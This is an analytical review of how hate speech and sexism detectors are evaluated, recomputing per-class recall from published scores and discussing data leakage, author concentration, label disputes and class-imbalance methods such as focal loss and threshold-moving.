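On the smaller set with amateur labels, the CNN's micro F1 is 0.92, its macro F1 is 0.66 and its F1 on racism is 0.22. The SVM has the same F1 on racism, but it finds 44% of the racist tweets, about 55 of 125, with a precision of 0.17, while the CNN finds 14%, about 18, with a precision of 0.56. But the SVM also mislabels 18% of harmless tweets, compared with 3% for the CNN. The CNN's higher averages reflect far fewer mistakes in total, mostly because it flags far fewer tweets.

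The CNN's result on the Davidson data is worse than it looks. Its micro F1 is 0.94, and 94.2% of the tweets in this version belong to the "non-hate" class, so a program that never flagged anything would score the same. The CNN's F1 on hate is 0.28 and its recall is 0.20. (Zhang and Luo's table gives its macro F1 as 0.69, but the two class scores average about 0.63.)

Recall can also change a lot while the average stays the same. Zhang and Luo tried several sets of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words. Their own best network found 21% of the hate tweets in the Davidson data with one set and 38% with another. The class recalls imply an accuracy of about 0.945 in both cases.

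A class can have poor recall without being tiny. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the CNN finds a smaller share of the sexist tweets than of the racist ones, although it has many more sexist tweets to learn from. Mishra and colleagues found the same for all three of their text-only models.

### Merged labels in recent benchmarks

*Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, the 2025 comparison of 38 models, merges racism and sexism in the Waseem and Hovy data into one "hateful" class, so its scores for that class don't show how well a model detects each. The merged class makes up 32% of the tweets. In the Davidson data, the paper merges hate and offensive tweets into a class that makes up 83%. Its best model overall is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that was trained further on each dataset and tested with five-fold cross-validation.

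On the merged Waseem and Hovy data, RoBERTa's accuracy is 85.9% and its F1 is 89.7%, with a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 90.8%. These look like scores for the hateful class, but the arithmetic doesn't allow it. For a class with prevalence p, the share of all tweets that the program gets wrong is

p × (1 − recall) + p × recall × (1/precision − 1)

The reported error is 14%. Setting p to 0.68, the share of harmless tweets, gives that error, while setting it to 0.32, the share of hateful tweets, gives about 7%. The F1 of 89.7% must therefore belong to the non-hateful class. For the hateful class, the same figures imply a recall of about 76%, a precision of about 80% and an F1 of about 78%.

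That allows a rough comparison with 2019. The recurrent network that Mishra and colleagues tested labeled 70% of the abusive tweets correctly. It flagged at least that many as abusive, and possibly more, since it may have labeled some racist tweets as sexist or the reverse. RoBERTa flags 76%, so the improvement over six years is at most about six points. The false alarm rates are also similar, at about 9% of harmless tweets for RoBERTa and 10% for the older network. The versions of the dataset differ slightly, but on this evidence progress has been slow.

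It is unknown whether RoBERTa detects racism better or worse than sexism. It misses about 1,310 hateful tweets. The dataset has 1,976 racist tweets, so RoBERTa could be flagging anywhere from 34% of them, if every missed tweet is racist, to 100%, if none are.

On the merged Davidson data, RoBERTa has an F1 of 97.9%, and this time the score is for the hateful class. A program that flagged every tweet would get 90.8%, because the class is so large. RoBERTa's recall of 97.4% means it misses about 540 of the 20,620 merged tweets. If all of those came from the 1,430 originally labeled hate speech, it would be finding only 62% of the hate speech. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, but the published scores don't rule out this worst case.

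*Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* also merges the hateful and offensive classes of the Davidson tweets. It tests on a fixed fifth of the tweets, chosen to have a representative mix of the two classes that remain after merging, so the number of hate tweets in the test set is left to chance. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of language models that take on personas, counts all 20,620 merged tweets as hate speech, and they make up most of its sample of 22,127 posts. At least 87% of the "hate speech" in that study therefore consists of tweets that the original crowd workers judged offensive but not hateful.

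*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) uses a dataset with the labels "abusive", "hateful", "normal" and "spam", either as they stand or merged into two classes. The baseline model has an accuracy of 0.814 and a recall of 0.654. Weighted recall would equal accuracy, so this must be macro recall. For the accuracy to be that high, at least one class must have a recall of 0.81 or more, and another must then have 0.60 or less to bring the average down to 0.654. Readers can't tell from the four overall scores which class has the low recall.

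### Class-level results since 2025

The gap between abusive and harmless posts seems to have narrowed most when the task is simply to decide whether a post is sexist. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on labeled examples. On tweets from EXIST 2025, a sexism detection contest, the version with class weighting and an adjusted threshold has an F1 of 0.81 on sexist tweets and a macro F1 of 0.83, so its F1 on non-sexist tweets must be about 0.84, only three points higher. The best model in Zhang and Luo's results on the Waseem and Hovy data had an F1 of 0.68 on sexism and 0.88 on harmless tweets.

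Some of that improvement may come from the data, since F1 depends on how common a class is. Alajmi and Pergola also do not report recall for the sexist class.

Scores fall when models have to sort sexism into kinds. The EDOS dataset, built for another contest in 2023, has over 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab. Its first task is to separate sexist from non-sexist comments, and the other two are to sort the sexist comments into four categories and into eleven. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, and got macro F1 scores of 0.85, 0.69 and 0.51 on the three tasks. Alajmi and Pergola's fine-tuned Llama scored 0.90, 0.63 and 0.42.

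In the four-way task, the Llama model's F1 ranges from 0.73 on derogation (454 test comments) to 0.54 on "prejudiced discussions" (94). In the eleven-way task, it ranges from 0.70 to 0.10, with the lowest score on condescending explanations and unwelcome advice, a class with only 14 comments. These errors are less serious in one respect than those on the Twitter datasets, because every comment in these two tasks is sexist and a misclassified comment is still labelled as some kind of sexism.

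Alajmi and Pergola then took the comments for which the Llama model's predictions were uncertain and had larger models debate each one, in roles such as linguist and psychologist, before a "judge" model decided. Their best version raised macro F1 on the eleven categories from 0.42 to 0.59. But 83% of that gain comes from two classes that together contain 32 of the 970 test comments. On the other nine classes, the average F1 rose only from 0.475 to 0.51.

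The scores on the two small classes rose to 0.97 and 0.93. These classes have so few comments that only one combination of counts fits each score, and in both cases the system found every comment in the class. Alajmi and Pergola attribute the improvement to the debate between perspectives. They may be right, but the larger models had a macro F1 of only about 0.28 on the same task with a simple prompt, so a result this good needs replication.

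F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19 on comments that support the mistreatment of individual women, and from 0.24 to 0.20 on comments that support systemic discrimination. But in the four-way task, which combines these two classes into one category called prejudiced discussions, F1 for that category rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

Khan and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for the eleven-way task, but it shows only how the counts changed after they added synthetic training examples. Correctly labeled comments rose by 42 in the class for dehumanizing attacks and sexual objectification and by 8 in the class for condescending explanations. If they used the same 970 test comments as Alajmi and Pergola, those classes have 57 and 14 comments. Recall would then have been at most 26% and 43% without the synthetic examples, and at least 74% and 57% with them.

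Another of their figures is harder to interpret. They write that the DeBERTa model misclassified 2,518 sexist training comments as non-sexist, but they count only 3,398 sexist comments in the dataset. Taken literally, these numbers imply a recall of 26%, which is incompatible with the model's macro F1 of 0.85. A table of class scores would have cleared this up.

*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), on kinds of sexism in social media videos, reports per-class results in an appendix table, but only as F1 scores.

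For hate speech as a whole, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, compared six models on several datasets. One dataset has 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, of which 1,196 (10.9%) are hate speech. Nge and colleagues report accuracy, macro F1 and various weighted averages, including weighted recall, which is accuracy again. With only two classes, however, it's possible to recover the recall on hate speech. Let e be the error rate and a the share of all sentences that a model correctly labels as hate. Then

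macro F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + e) + 2(1 − e − a) / (2(1 − e − a) + e)]

Solving for a and dividing by 0.109 gives the last column of this table. The scores are for the models with standard training.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Implied recall on hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.897 | 0.558 | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.911 | 0.733 | 43% |
| DistilBERT | 0.921 | 0.772 | 52% |
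| DeBERTaV3 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 66% |
| RoBERTa | 0.931 | 0.811 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.932 | 0.815 | 63% |

The word-counting method finds one hateful sentence in ten, yet its accuracy is almost 90%. A program that flagged nothing would be 89% accurate. The newest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is only 3.5 points more accurate than the word-counting method but finds six times as much hate speech, though it still misses more than a third. DeBERTaV3 appears to find slightly more than gpt-oss-20b, despite lower scores on both averages.

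Zia and Malik's confusion matrix contradicts their reported F1 of 97.0% and accuracy of 96.1% on the three Davidson classes. The program labeled 1,972 hate tweets correctly and 900 as offensive or neither, so recall on hate is 69%. It also wrongly labeled 1,048 other tweets as hate. Together, these 1,948 mistakes are 23% of the 8,595 test items, so accuracy can't be higher than 77%. The reported F1 is also higher than both the overall precision (96.8%) and the overall recall (96.1%), which is impossible with any standard average.

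Of these recent studies, only Zia and Malik's keeps racism and sexism as separate classes, in a second dataset of 13,000 posts with six labels. Their program correctly labels 737 racist and 724 sexist posts, but they don't give the total for either class. If the reported accuracy of 95% is right, the program makes about 215 mistakes, so recall on each of the two classes is at least 77%. The test set again seems too large. It has about 4,290 posts, but their stated 15% split would give 1,950, so synthetic or repeated examples may have made this test easier too.

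## Why detectors miss racist and sexist posts: evidence from the datasets

Racist posts are rare in most of these datasets, which is the obvious explanation for low recall. A program trained on few racist posts learns little about racism, and when a post is ambiguous, the label "neither" is usually more likely to be correct.

In the Waseem and Hovy data, several programs have higher recall on racism than on sexism, even though sexism is the larger class. This seems to show that scarcity alone doesn't explain low recall, but one person wrote nearly all of the racist tweets, which probably makes them unusually easy to recognize.

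### Shared vocabulary

Zhang and Luo argue that the bigger problem is vocabulary, because hateful tweets mostly use the same words as harmless ones. They measure this with a "uniqueness score". A word is unique to a class if it appears in tweets of that class and in no others. For a tweet t that belongs to class c, the score is

u(t) = (number of different words in t that are unique to c) / (number of different words in t)

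A racist tweet with ten different words, two of which appear only in racist tweets, scores 0.2. A lower score means that a smaller share of the tweet's words indicate its class on their own.

In the amateur-labelled version of Waseem's smaller dataset, 81% of the racist tweets and 76% of the sexist ones score 0.2 or lower, and about half of each group score zero. Only 3% of the racist tweets and 2% of the sexist ones score 0.4 or higher, compared with 17% of the harmless tweets. The pattern is very similar in the larger datasets, where racism and sexism are more common, so Zhang and Luo doubt that collecting more data would be enough.

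The score doesn't separate overlap from scarcity very well, though, because it tends to be low for any small class. Suppose someone had labeled the tweets in that dataset at random, and a word occurs in exactly two of them. If one of the two is racist, the chance that the other is also racist is 1.9%. If one is harmless, the chance that the other is also harmless is about 82%. Harmless tweets would therefore score much higher than racist ones even with random labels. Some of the gap in the real data must come from this effect, but the published figures don't show how much.

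Detectors can still catch a tweet with a low score. Zhang and Luo designed their networks to pick up combinations such as "refugees" with "deported", since neither word indicates hate by itself. The networks correctly labeled some tweets that the older CNN had mislabeled. On the Waseem and Hovy data, often 50 to 60% of those tweets had a score of zero.

### What the errors look like

Zhang and Luo also searched a sample of 200 tweets by hand for ones that every method had mislabeled, and sorted the errors by cause.

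| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit meaning | 46% | A tweet that equates gender equality with genocide |
| Misleading words | 24% | "White trash", which some people proudly call themselves |
| Missing context | 18% | A bland sentence with a link to a hateful video |
| Disputable label | 12% | A remark about a tennis serve, labeled sexist |

The sample covers all classes, so the errors include harmless tweets that the programs flagged. The share of implicit posts among missed racist and sexist tweets could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

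The table doesn't list a shortage of training examples as a cause, but reading missed tweets could not have revealed one. A reader who recognizes that a missed tweet is sarcastic still can't tell whether the program would have caught it after training on another thousand sarcastic examples.

Unfamiliar words may also cause detectors to miss posts. People disguise slurs with odd spellings or replace them with code words such as "Skype". *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of the field, cites a study that found rare or unknown words in 30% of missed posts in Wikipedia data and 43% in Twitter data. These figures would be more informative alongside the share of correctly detected posts that contain such words.

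### Nearly all the racism from one account

Waseem and Hovy reported that 9 users wrote all the racist tweets and 613 wrote the sexist ones, but one or two users wrote a large share of each. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) found that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) attributed 99% of the racist tweets to one user and more than 70% of the sexist tweets to two. The two teams had slightly different copies of the data.

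A program can therefore score well on detecting racism by learning how one person writes. Arango and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that ignores the text of the tweets and labels everything from the first user racist, everything from the second user sexist and the rest "neither". It would find 96% of the racism and 44% of the sexism, and they calculate that its overall F1 would be 87%. Most real programs aren't given usernames, but Wiegand and colleagues point out that they can learn an author's style and favorite topics from the text.

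The remedy is to split the data by user, so that nobody's tweets are in both the training and test sets. *You Are What You Tweet* (Chaudhry and Lease, 2020) tested the same model with and without this split.

| Measure | Split by tweet | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: accuracy | 85.1% | 76.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy: recall on sexism | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| Davidson: accuracy | 89.1% | 88.9% |
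| Davidson: recall on hate speech | 24.3% | 22.1% |

Recall on sexism halves on the Waseem and Hovy data, so recall for a single class can also be badly inflated. Almost nothing changes on the Davidson data, so its low recall on hate speech must have another cause.

Arango and colleagues also split the Waseem and Hovy data by user, after merging racism and sexism into one "hateful" class. Their two models found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. These figures are probably weak evidence about how well the models detect racism. The researchers kept at least 85% of each class in the training set, so the user who wrote 96% of the racist tweets was always in it, which left at most 4% of the racist tweets for testing.

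### Test data in the training set

Arango and colleagues examined the two models with the best published results on the Waseem and Hovy data, which had F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both scores were too high because test data had leaked into training.

In the first model, by Badjatiya and colleagues (2017), a neural network learns word embeddings from the labeled tweets, and a second program uses those embeddings to classify each tweet. The code excluded test tweets when training the second program but not when training the neural network, so the embeddings already reflected the test tweets' labels.

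Agrawal and Awekar (2018), who built the second model, tried to make up for the shortage of hateful tweets by oversampling, which means repeating examples of a small class. They included each hateful tweet three times before splitting the data into training and test sets. If 15% of the tweets go into the test set and one copy of a tweet lands there, the chance that both other copies do too is only about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). A program that only memorized its training data would therefore recognize about 98% of the hateful test tweets. Arango and colleagues give this figure as 38%, but that is the share of all hateful tweets that have copies in both sets. Most of the others are only in the training set, so they don't count towards recall.

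Arango and colleagues fixed each leak and ran the models again.

| Model | Class | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | racism | 93.5% | 64.0% | 94.0% | 70.2% |
| | sexism | 87.5% | 47.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% |
| | neither | 96.8% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 88.1% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | racism | 96.0% | 81.3% | 95.4% | 75.0% |
| | sexism | 97.0% | 77.4% | 94.6% | 75.5% |
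| | neither | 91.7% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 88.3% |

The leaks inflated recall on racism and sexism far more than recall on harmless tweets. Fixing them lowered the first model's recall on sexism by 40 points and on harmless tweets by 2. The corrected figures are probably too high as well, because these tests still had the same users in the training and test sets.

The researchers then built a training set with a better mix of users by allowing at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding the hateful tweets from the Davidson data. They tested the two models on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 contest on hate speech against immigrants and women, 42% of which are hateful. The models found about 13% of the hateful tweets when trained on the original data, compared with 64% and 87% when trained on the new set.

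Much of the gain in recall came from flagging far more tweets of every kind. The models now also flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets. Their precision was 45% and 48%, only slightly above the 42% that a program would get by flagging everything.

### Keywords and topics

Hateful posts are so rare on social media that a random sample contains very few. Researchers therefore collect posts by searching for words they expect hateful posts to contain, which affects what a dataset can show about recall.

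Waseem and Hovy used 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The text fragments that best predicted racism in their classifier were nearly all pieces of "Islam" and "Muslim", words that anyone needs to discuss the religion.

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets and expected lower scores where more of the abuse is implicit. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, only 44% of the abusive tweets contain a word from a list of abusive terms, but a simple classifier still got a macro F1 of 80.5% at separating abusive from harmless tweets. The tweets' topics seem to explain the high score. Many of the sexist tweets complain about women as football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse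 in the dataset.

The classifier had been finding some of the implicit sexism because of the word "football". Wiegand and colleagues gave it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, and it flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. When they removed 25 topic words with no real connection to abuse, macro F1 fell to 74.7% and the average recall of the two classes fell from 80.1% to 74.4%.

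A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored only 53 to 62% on the other five datasets. Classifiers trained on either of the two datasets closest to random samples scored about 85% when tested on the other. Topics such as *My Kitchen Rules* and football commentary are easy to spot once someone looks for them. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) recommends checking for such topic bias with topic modeling, which automatically groups posts by subject, before paying people to label the posts.

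The Davidson data have a different problem because Davidson and colleagues collected tweets that contained terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, later checked three datasets against a list of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words.

| Dataset | Hateful or abusive posts | Of these, without a listed word | Harmless posts with a listed word |
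|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1,430 | 22 (2%) | 96% |
| Founta | 4,965 | 2,292 (46%) | 8% |
| AbuseEval | 2,927 | 2,163 (74%) | 6% |

Founta contains about 100,000 tweets and comes closer to a random sample. AbuseEval contains 14,100 posts, with separate labels for abusive and merely offensive language.

The Davidson data has only 22 hateful tweets that contain no listed word, which is too few to measure recall well on hate speech without slurs or swearing. A test set with a fifth of the data would have about four of them. The listed words also do little to distinguish the classes, because 96% of the harmless tweets contain one. The list is broad and includes words such as "bird" and "charlie".

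Davidson and colleagues noticed that the hateful tweets their program missed tended not to contain the strongest slurs. Recall was low even though most of the tweets in their data contained a listed word, so it would probably be lower still on a dataset where half the hate speech contains none.

### Deleted tweets

The Waseem and Hovy dataset has also been shrinking as tweets disappear from Twitter. In late 2018, Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 1,851 of the racist tweets. Bodapati, Gella and colleagues retrieved only 17 of the 1,970 racist tweets for *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019), along with 2,914 sexist and 8,239 harmless ones. A year later, Chaudhry and Lease found 6 racist tweets. One account posted nearly all the racist tweets, so suspending it would have removed most of them.

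Chaudhry and Lease dropped racism from their experiment, but Bodapati and colleagues kept the class. They reported weighted F1 without separate scores for each class. Racism now had a weight of 0.15%, so a program that missed all 17 racist tweets would lose only about 0.15 points. The paper's scores therefore reflect almost entirely how well the models classify sexist and harmless tweets. BERT, the best-known model in the comparison, ranges from 72% to 97% across five splits of the data. Chance would produce far less variation with over 2,000 tweets in each split, so the splits were probably not random.

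It helps to check how many racist tweets are in the copy of this dataset that a paper tests on. Copies that include the tweets' text still have nearly all the racist tweets.

### Disputed labels

Recall depends on human labels, and people often disagree about them. Waseem and Hovy labeled their tweets themselves and asked an outside reviewer, a gender studies student, to check the labels. Of the disagreements, 85% were about sexism. When the reviewer changed a label, she changed it to "neither" 98% of the time. For example, Waseem and Hovy had labeled a complaint about lemon tarts on *My Kitchen Rules* as sexist, but she saw nothing sexist in it.

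The overall kappa of 0.84 looks high (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but most tweets are harmless and easy to agree on. If the reviewer checked the whole dataset, that kappa implies roughly 1,300 disagreements, about 1,100 of them over sexism. That is a third as many as there are tweets in the sexist class. Where the researchers kept their original label, a program that gives the reviewer's label instead loses recall.

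The hate class in the Davidson data is even more contested. Crowd workers labeled about 5% of the tweets as hate speech by majority vote but only 1.3% unanimously. Davidson and colleagues think that some of the tweets their program "missed" were mislabeled as hate speech. One of these uses a sexist insult to complain about curiosity, and perhaps a worker took "Curiosity" for a person. Another criticizes the name of the Washington Redskins football team.

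The workers tended to label sexist tweets "offensive" rather than hateful, so most of these tweets were outside the hate class before anyone trained a model. A model that reproduced the workers' labels perfectly would have 100% recall on hate speech and still label most sexist tweets "offensive". This problem doesn't show up in any score, unlike low recall, which is visible in a full table of results.

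The best recent evidence on annotator disagreement comes from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a study of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect labeled each comment as sexist or not, and the researchers kept all three labels. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.53. One annotator dissented on 43% of the comments in the sexist class, compared with 28% of the others.

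Bazaid and Zubiaga tested two Arabic encoders, which are smaller language models they trained on the dataset, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a large general-purpose model given only instructions and a few examples. Across the test sets, the three models were wrong on 30 to 45% of the contested comments and 9 to 23% of the unanimous ones.

| Comments labeled sexist by | Encoders | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
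| all three annotators | miss 12–26% | misses 3–11% |
| one annotator (majority label: not sexist) | – | flags 51–59% |

The encoders were most often wrong on comments that two of the three annotators had called sexist, missing 31 to 56% of them. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes were false positives, such as flagging religious advice about modest dress that none of the three annotators had called sexist. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra has a macro F1 of 0.80 and the better encoder has 0.77, so the averages don't show that the models make different kinds of mistakes.

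Disagreement among annotators can't explain all the misses, because the encoders also missed many comments that all three annotators called sexist. In one analysis, the researchers looked at 73 sexist comments that both encoders missed and GPT-5.6 Terra found. In 21 of them, the sexist generalization is part of a longer story, and another 20 tell women how to behave or praise them for keeping to traditional roles. Such comments rarely contain an insult. Only one person sorted the comments, and the sample included only comments that models had got wrong, so the counts don't show how often the encoders miss each kind.

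The real recall could be lower than measured. To get enough sexist comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga used another language model to screen 77,603 comments and oversampled the ones it flagged, so the dataset probably underrepresents sexist comments that a language model doesn't recognize.

### Separating scarcity, hard content and disputed labels

Sexist content makes up 42% of the Arabic dataset. On the combined test set, the encoders still missed 20 to 22% of the comments that all three annotators labeled sexist. The most likely cause is that the content itself is hard to classify, since sexism isn't rare in the Arabic data and the annotators agreed on the labels of the missed comments.

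Even so, a shortage of examples may partly explain the low recall. The encoders were trained on about 1,900 sexist comments, spread over three dialects and many kinds of sexism. A class can be common in a dataset and still include very few examples of a particular kind, such as sarcastic victim-blaming.

The three causes are harder to separate in the Davidson data. For each class, the next table shows the recall that Chaudhry and Lease measured after splitting the data by user, and the share of posts on which the original workers were unanimous.

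| Class | Tweets retrieved | Unanimous labels | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,118 | about 23% | 22% |
| Neither | 2,978 | about 70% | 81% |
| Offensive | 13,931 | about 68% | 96% |

The "offensive" and "neither" classes have about the same share of unanimous labels, but "offensive" has nearly five times as many tweets and its recall is 15 points higher. Class size may well explain that difference. "Neither" has less than three times as many tweets as hate speech, yet its recall is 59 points higher. Size alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference, and disputed labels may well explain much of the rest. But hate speech also shares most of its vocabulary with offensive language, so it would be hard to recognize even if everyone agreed on the labels.

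These studies can't show how much each cause contributes, because they compare classes that differ in several ways at once. In the Waseem and Hovy data, racism and sexism differ in the number of tweets, the number of authors, the topics and the amount of disagreement. The causes also overlap within a single post. For example, a sarcastic remark is hard for a program to recognize, people are likely to disagree about it, and the dataset may have only a handful like it. To measure the effect of scarcity, researchers would have to change only the number of training examples, for instance by training on half of the hateful tweets and seeing how far recall falls on the same test set.

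## Experiments on raising recall for rare classes

Developers usually try to raise recall on a rare class by compensating for its small size. They can change the training data, the formula that scores mistakes during training, or the rule that turns a program's probabilities into labels. Any of these changes can make a program find more racist posts, but it is harder to tell whether the program has become better at recognizing racism or just flags more posts overall.

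### Resampling and augmentation

Random oversampling repeats examples of a rare class in the training data, and random undersampling deletes examples of a common one. *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) describes both in terms of the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The Davidson data has 19,190 offensive tweets and 1,430 hate tweets, a ratio of 13.4. To bring the ratio down to 5, oversampling would repeat randomly chosen hate tweets until there were 3,838, while undersampling would delete randomly chosen offensive tweets until 7,150 were left.

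Oversampling adds no new information, and a program may memorize the repeated posts. Undersampling throws away real posts. Developers have to set the test data aside before oversampling to avoid the kind of leak that Arango and colleagues found.

Oversampling causes another problem in multi-label data. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* that repeating a post with both a rare and a common label makes the common label more frequent too. If most racist posts in a dataset were also sexist, oversampling the racist posts would add nearly as many sexist ones.

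Augmentation adds altered copies of rare-class posts, for example with some words replaced by synonyms, or new posts written by a language model. SMOTE uses the numerical representations of posts to create new points between a rare example and one of its near neighbors. Henning and colleagues describe SMOTE's results with neural networks for text as mixed.

### Weighted cross-entropy and focal loss

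Training adjusts a program to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the program gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss for one post is cross-entropy:

loss = −log p

Here p is the probability that the program gives to the post's true class. Every post counts equally, so the offensive tweets in the Davidson data have 13 times as much influence as the hate tweets. Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss by a weight α for the true class c:

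loss = −α_c × log p

A common choice is α_c = 1/N_c, where N_c is the number of training posts in class c. This gives every class the same total weight, so a mistake on a hate tweet counts 13.4 times as much as an equally bad mistake on an offensive one.

Focal loss gives less weight to posts that the program already classifies confidently:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Focal loss multiplies each post's cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, a post with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while a post with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. The formula doesn't depend on class size, so focal loss helps a rare class only if its posts are harder to classify than the others. Mislabeled posts are hard too, and focal loss gives them more influence, which is a drawback for a class as disputed as hate speech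 in the Davidson data. Weighted focal loss also multiplies the loss by a class weight α_c.

### The threshold that minimizes cost

Developers can also leave training alone and change the decision threshold. Suppose a program gives a post a probability p of being racist. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed racist post. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

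(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed post is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 7), or 0.125. For a post with p = 0.15, the expected harm is 0.85 from flagging it and 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 from leaving it up, so the program should flag it. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 15% of the posts with p = 0.15 really are racist. Class weights break calibration in a predictable way. If the loss counts racist posts w times as heavily, the program that minimizes it reports a probability q instead of p, where

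q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The weighted program flags a post when q exceeds 0.5, which happens when p exceeds 1 / (1 + w). With w = 7, this is 0.125 again. In theory, weighting the loss therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold. So does oversampling, since including each racist post seven times counts it seven times in the loss. Real programs don't minimize the loss perfectly on new posts, so the methods can give different results in practice. A developer who used the 0.125 threshold on the weighted program's probabilities would apply the weight of 7 twice and flag every post with more than a 2% chance of being racist.

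With several classes, developers can search for a separate threshold for each class, or add an offset to each class's log-probability and pick the class with the highest result. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser use a version that needs no search, dividing each class's probability by the class's share of the training data. With two classes, this flags a post whenever its probability of being abusive exceeds the share of abusive posts in that data. That threshold suits macro recall, but it doesn't account for the harm the errors cause.

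### Ten methods on eight datasets

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser fine-tuned BERT on eight English datasets, with and without each correction for class imbalance, and ran every combination three times. The smallest class makes up between 4% and 13% of each dataset. Their abstract mentions ten well-known methods, but the results cover eight: oversampling, undersampling, a mix of the two, word replacement with a language model, threshold-moving, weighted cross-entropy, focal loss and weighted focal loss. They also tried two new methods. One replaces abusive words with similar ones from a list of 3,331 terms, and the other adds posts from other abuse datasets.

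| Dataset | Smallest class | Macro F1 without correction | Best method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate Speech | 7% | 87.2 | Focal loss | 0.8 |
| Civil Comments | 8% | 76.0 | Posts from other datasets | 0.8 |
| Stormfront | 11% | 76.9 | Focal loss | 0.6 |
| US election tweets | 12% | 75.6 | Threshold-moving | 1.4 |
| Sexism (CMSB) | 13% | 84.4 | Threshold-moving | 0.6 |
| Founta | 4% | 62.7 | Undersampling | 1.7 |
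| Davidson | 6% | 74.7 | Undersampling | 1.9 |
| Misogyny (AMI) | 5% | 54.7 | Focal loss | 1.8 |

These gains are small and probably too high, because the table shows the best of ten methods, chosen after testing. On several datasets, scores varied between training runs by more than the gain. Oversampling and focal loss were the most reliable methods. Each beat the uncorrected model on seven datasets, and they raised the average macro F1 from 74.0 to 74.6 and 74.5, respectively. The word list helped on six datasets. Adding posts from elsewhere helped on only three of the six datasets where the researchers could try it. They attribute this to differences between platforms.

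Most of the methods are sensitive to their settings. Balancing the classes completely usually made results worse, and the researchers suggest starting with half the original imbalance ratio. For focal loss, the best γ was usually 0.2, a mild correction that reduces the loss on a post with p = 0.9 to about 63% of its original value. On the 3,000 election tweets, raising γ from 0.1 to 2 lowered F1 on the abusive class from 68 to 58. On the same dataset, giving the abusive class 90% of the class weight produced a macro F1 of 81 on the validation data (the labeled posts set aside for choosing settings), but giving it 99% produced 33.

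The study reports macro F1 and, in some analyses, F1 by class, but it doesn't report recall for any class. On the Davidson data, F1 on hate rose from 40.5 to 43.6 with oversampling and to 44.1 with the word list, but F1 alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from recall.

The researchers also varied the size of the Civil Comments sample. The uncorrected model's macro F1 rose from 76.0 with 5,000 comments to 79.2 with 20,000, and was the same with 40,000. A different sample of 5,000 with more toxic comments scored 79.0, and undersampling raised that to 81.5. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser take this as a sign that class balance matters more than sample size. But the test data presumably had more toxic comments too, which by itself raises F1.

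### Nearly doubling recall on the Davidson data

In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues trained logistic regression on word and character sequences from the Davidson tweets, using five random splits of the data, and reported recall. The paper first appeared in November 2024, but the version with these experiments is undated.

Class weights raised recall on hate from 26.6% to 48.5%. The share of offensive tweets that the program mislabeled as hate rose from 1.5% to 5.0%. Because offensive tweets are far more common than hateful ones, the program mislabeled about 336 more of them over the five test sets while finding about 157 more hateful tweets, roughly two new errors for each extra hateful tweet. Precision on hate fell from 55% to 41%.

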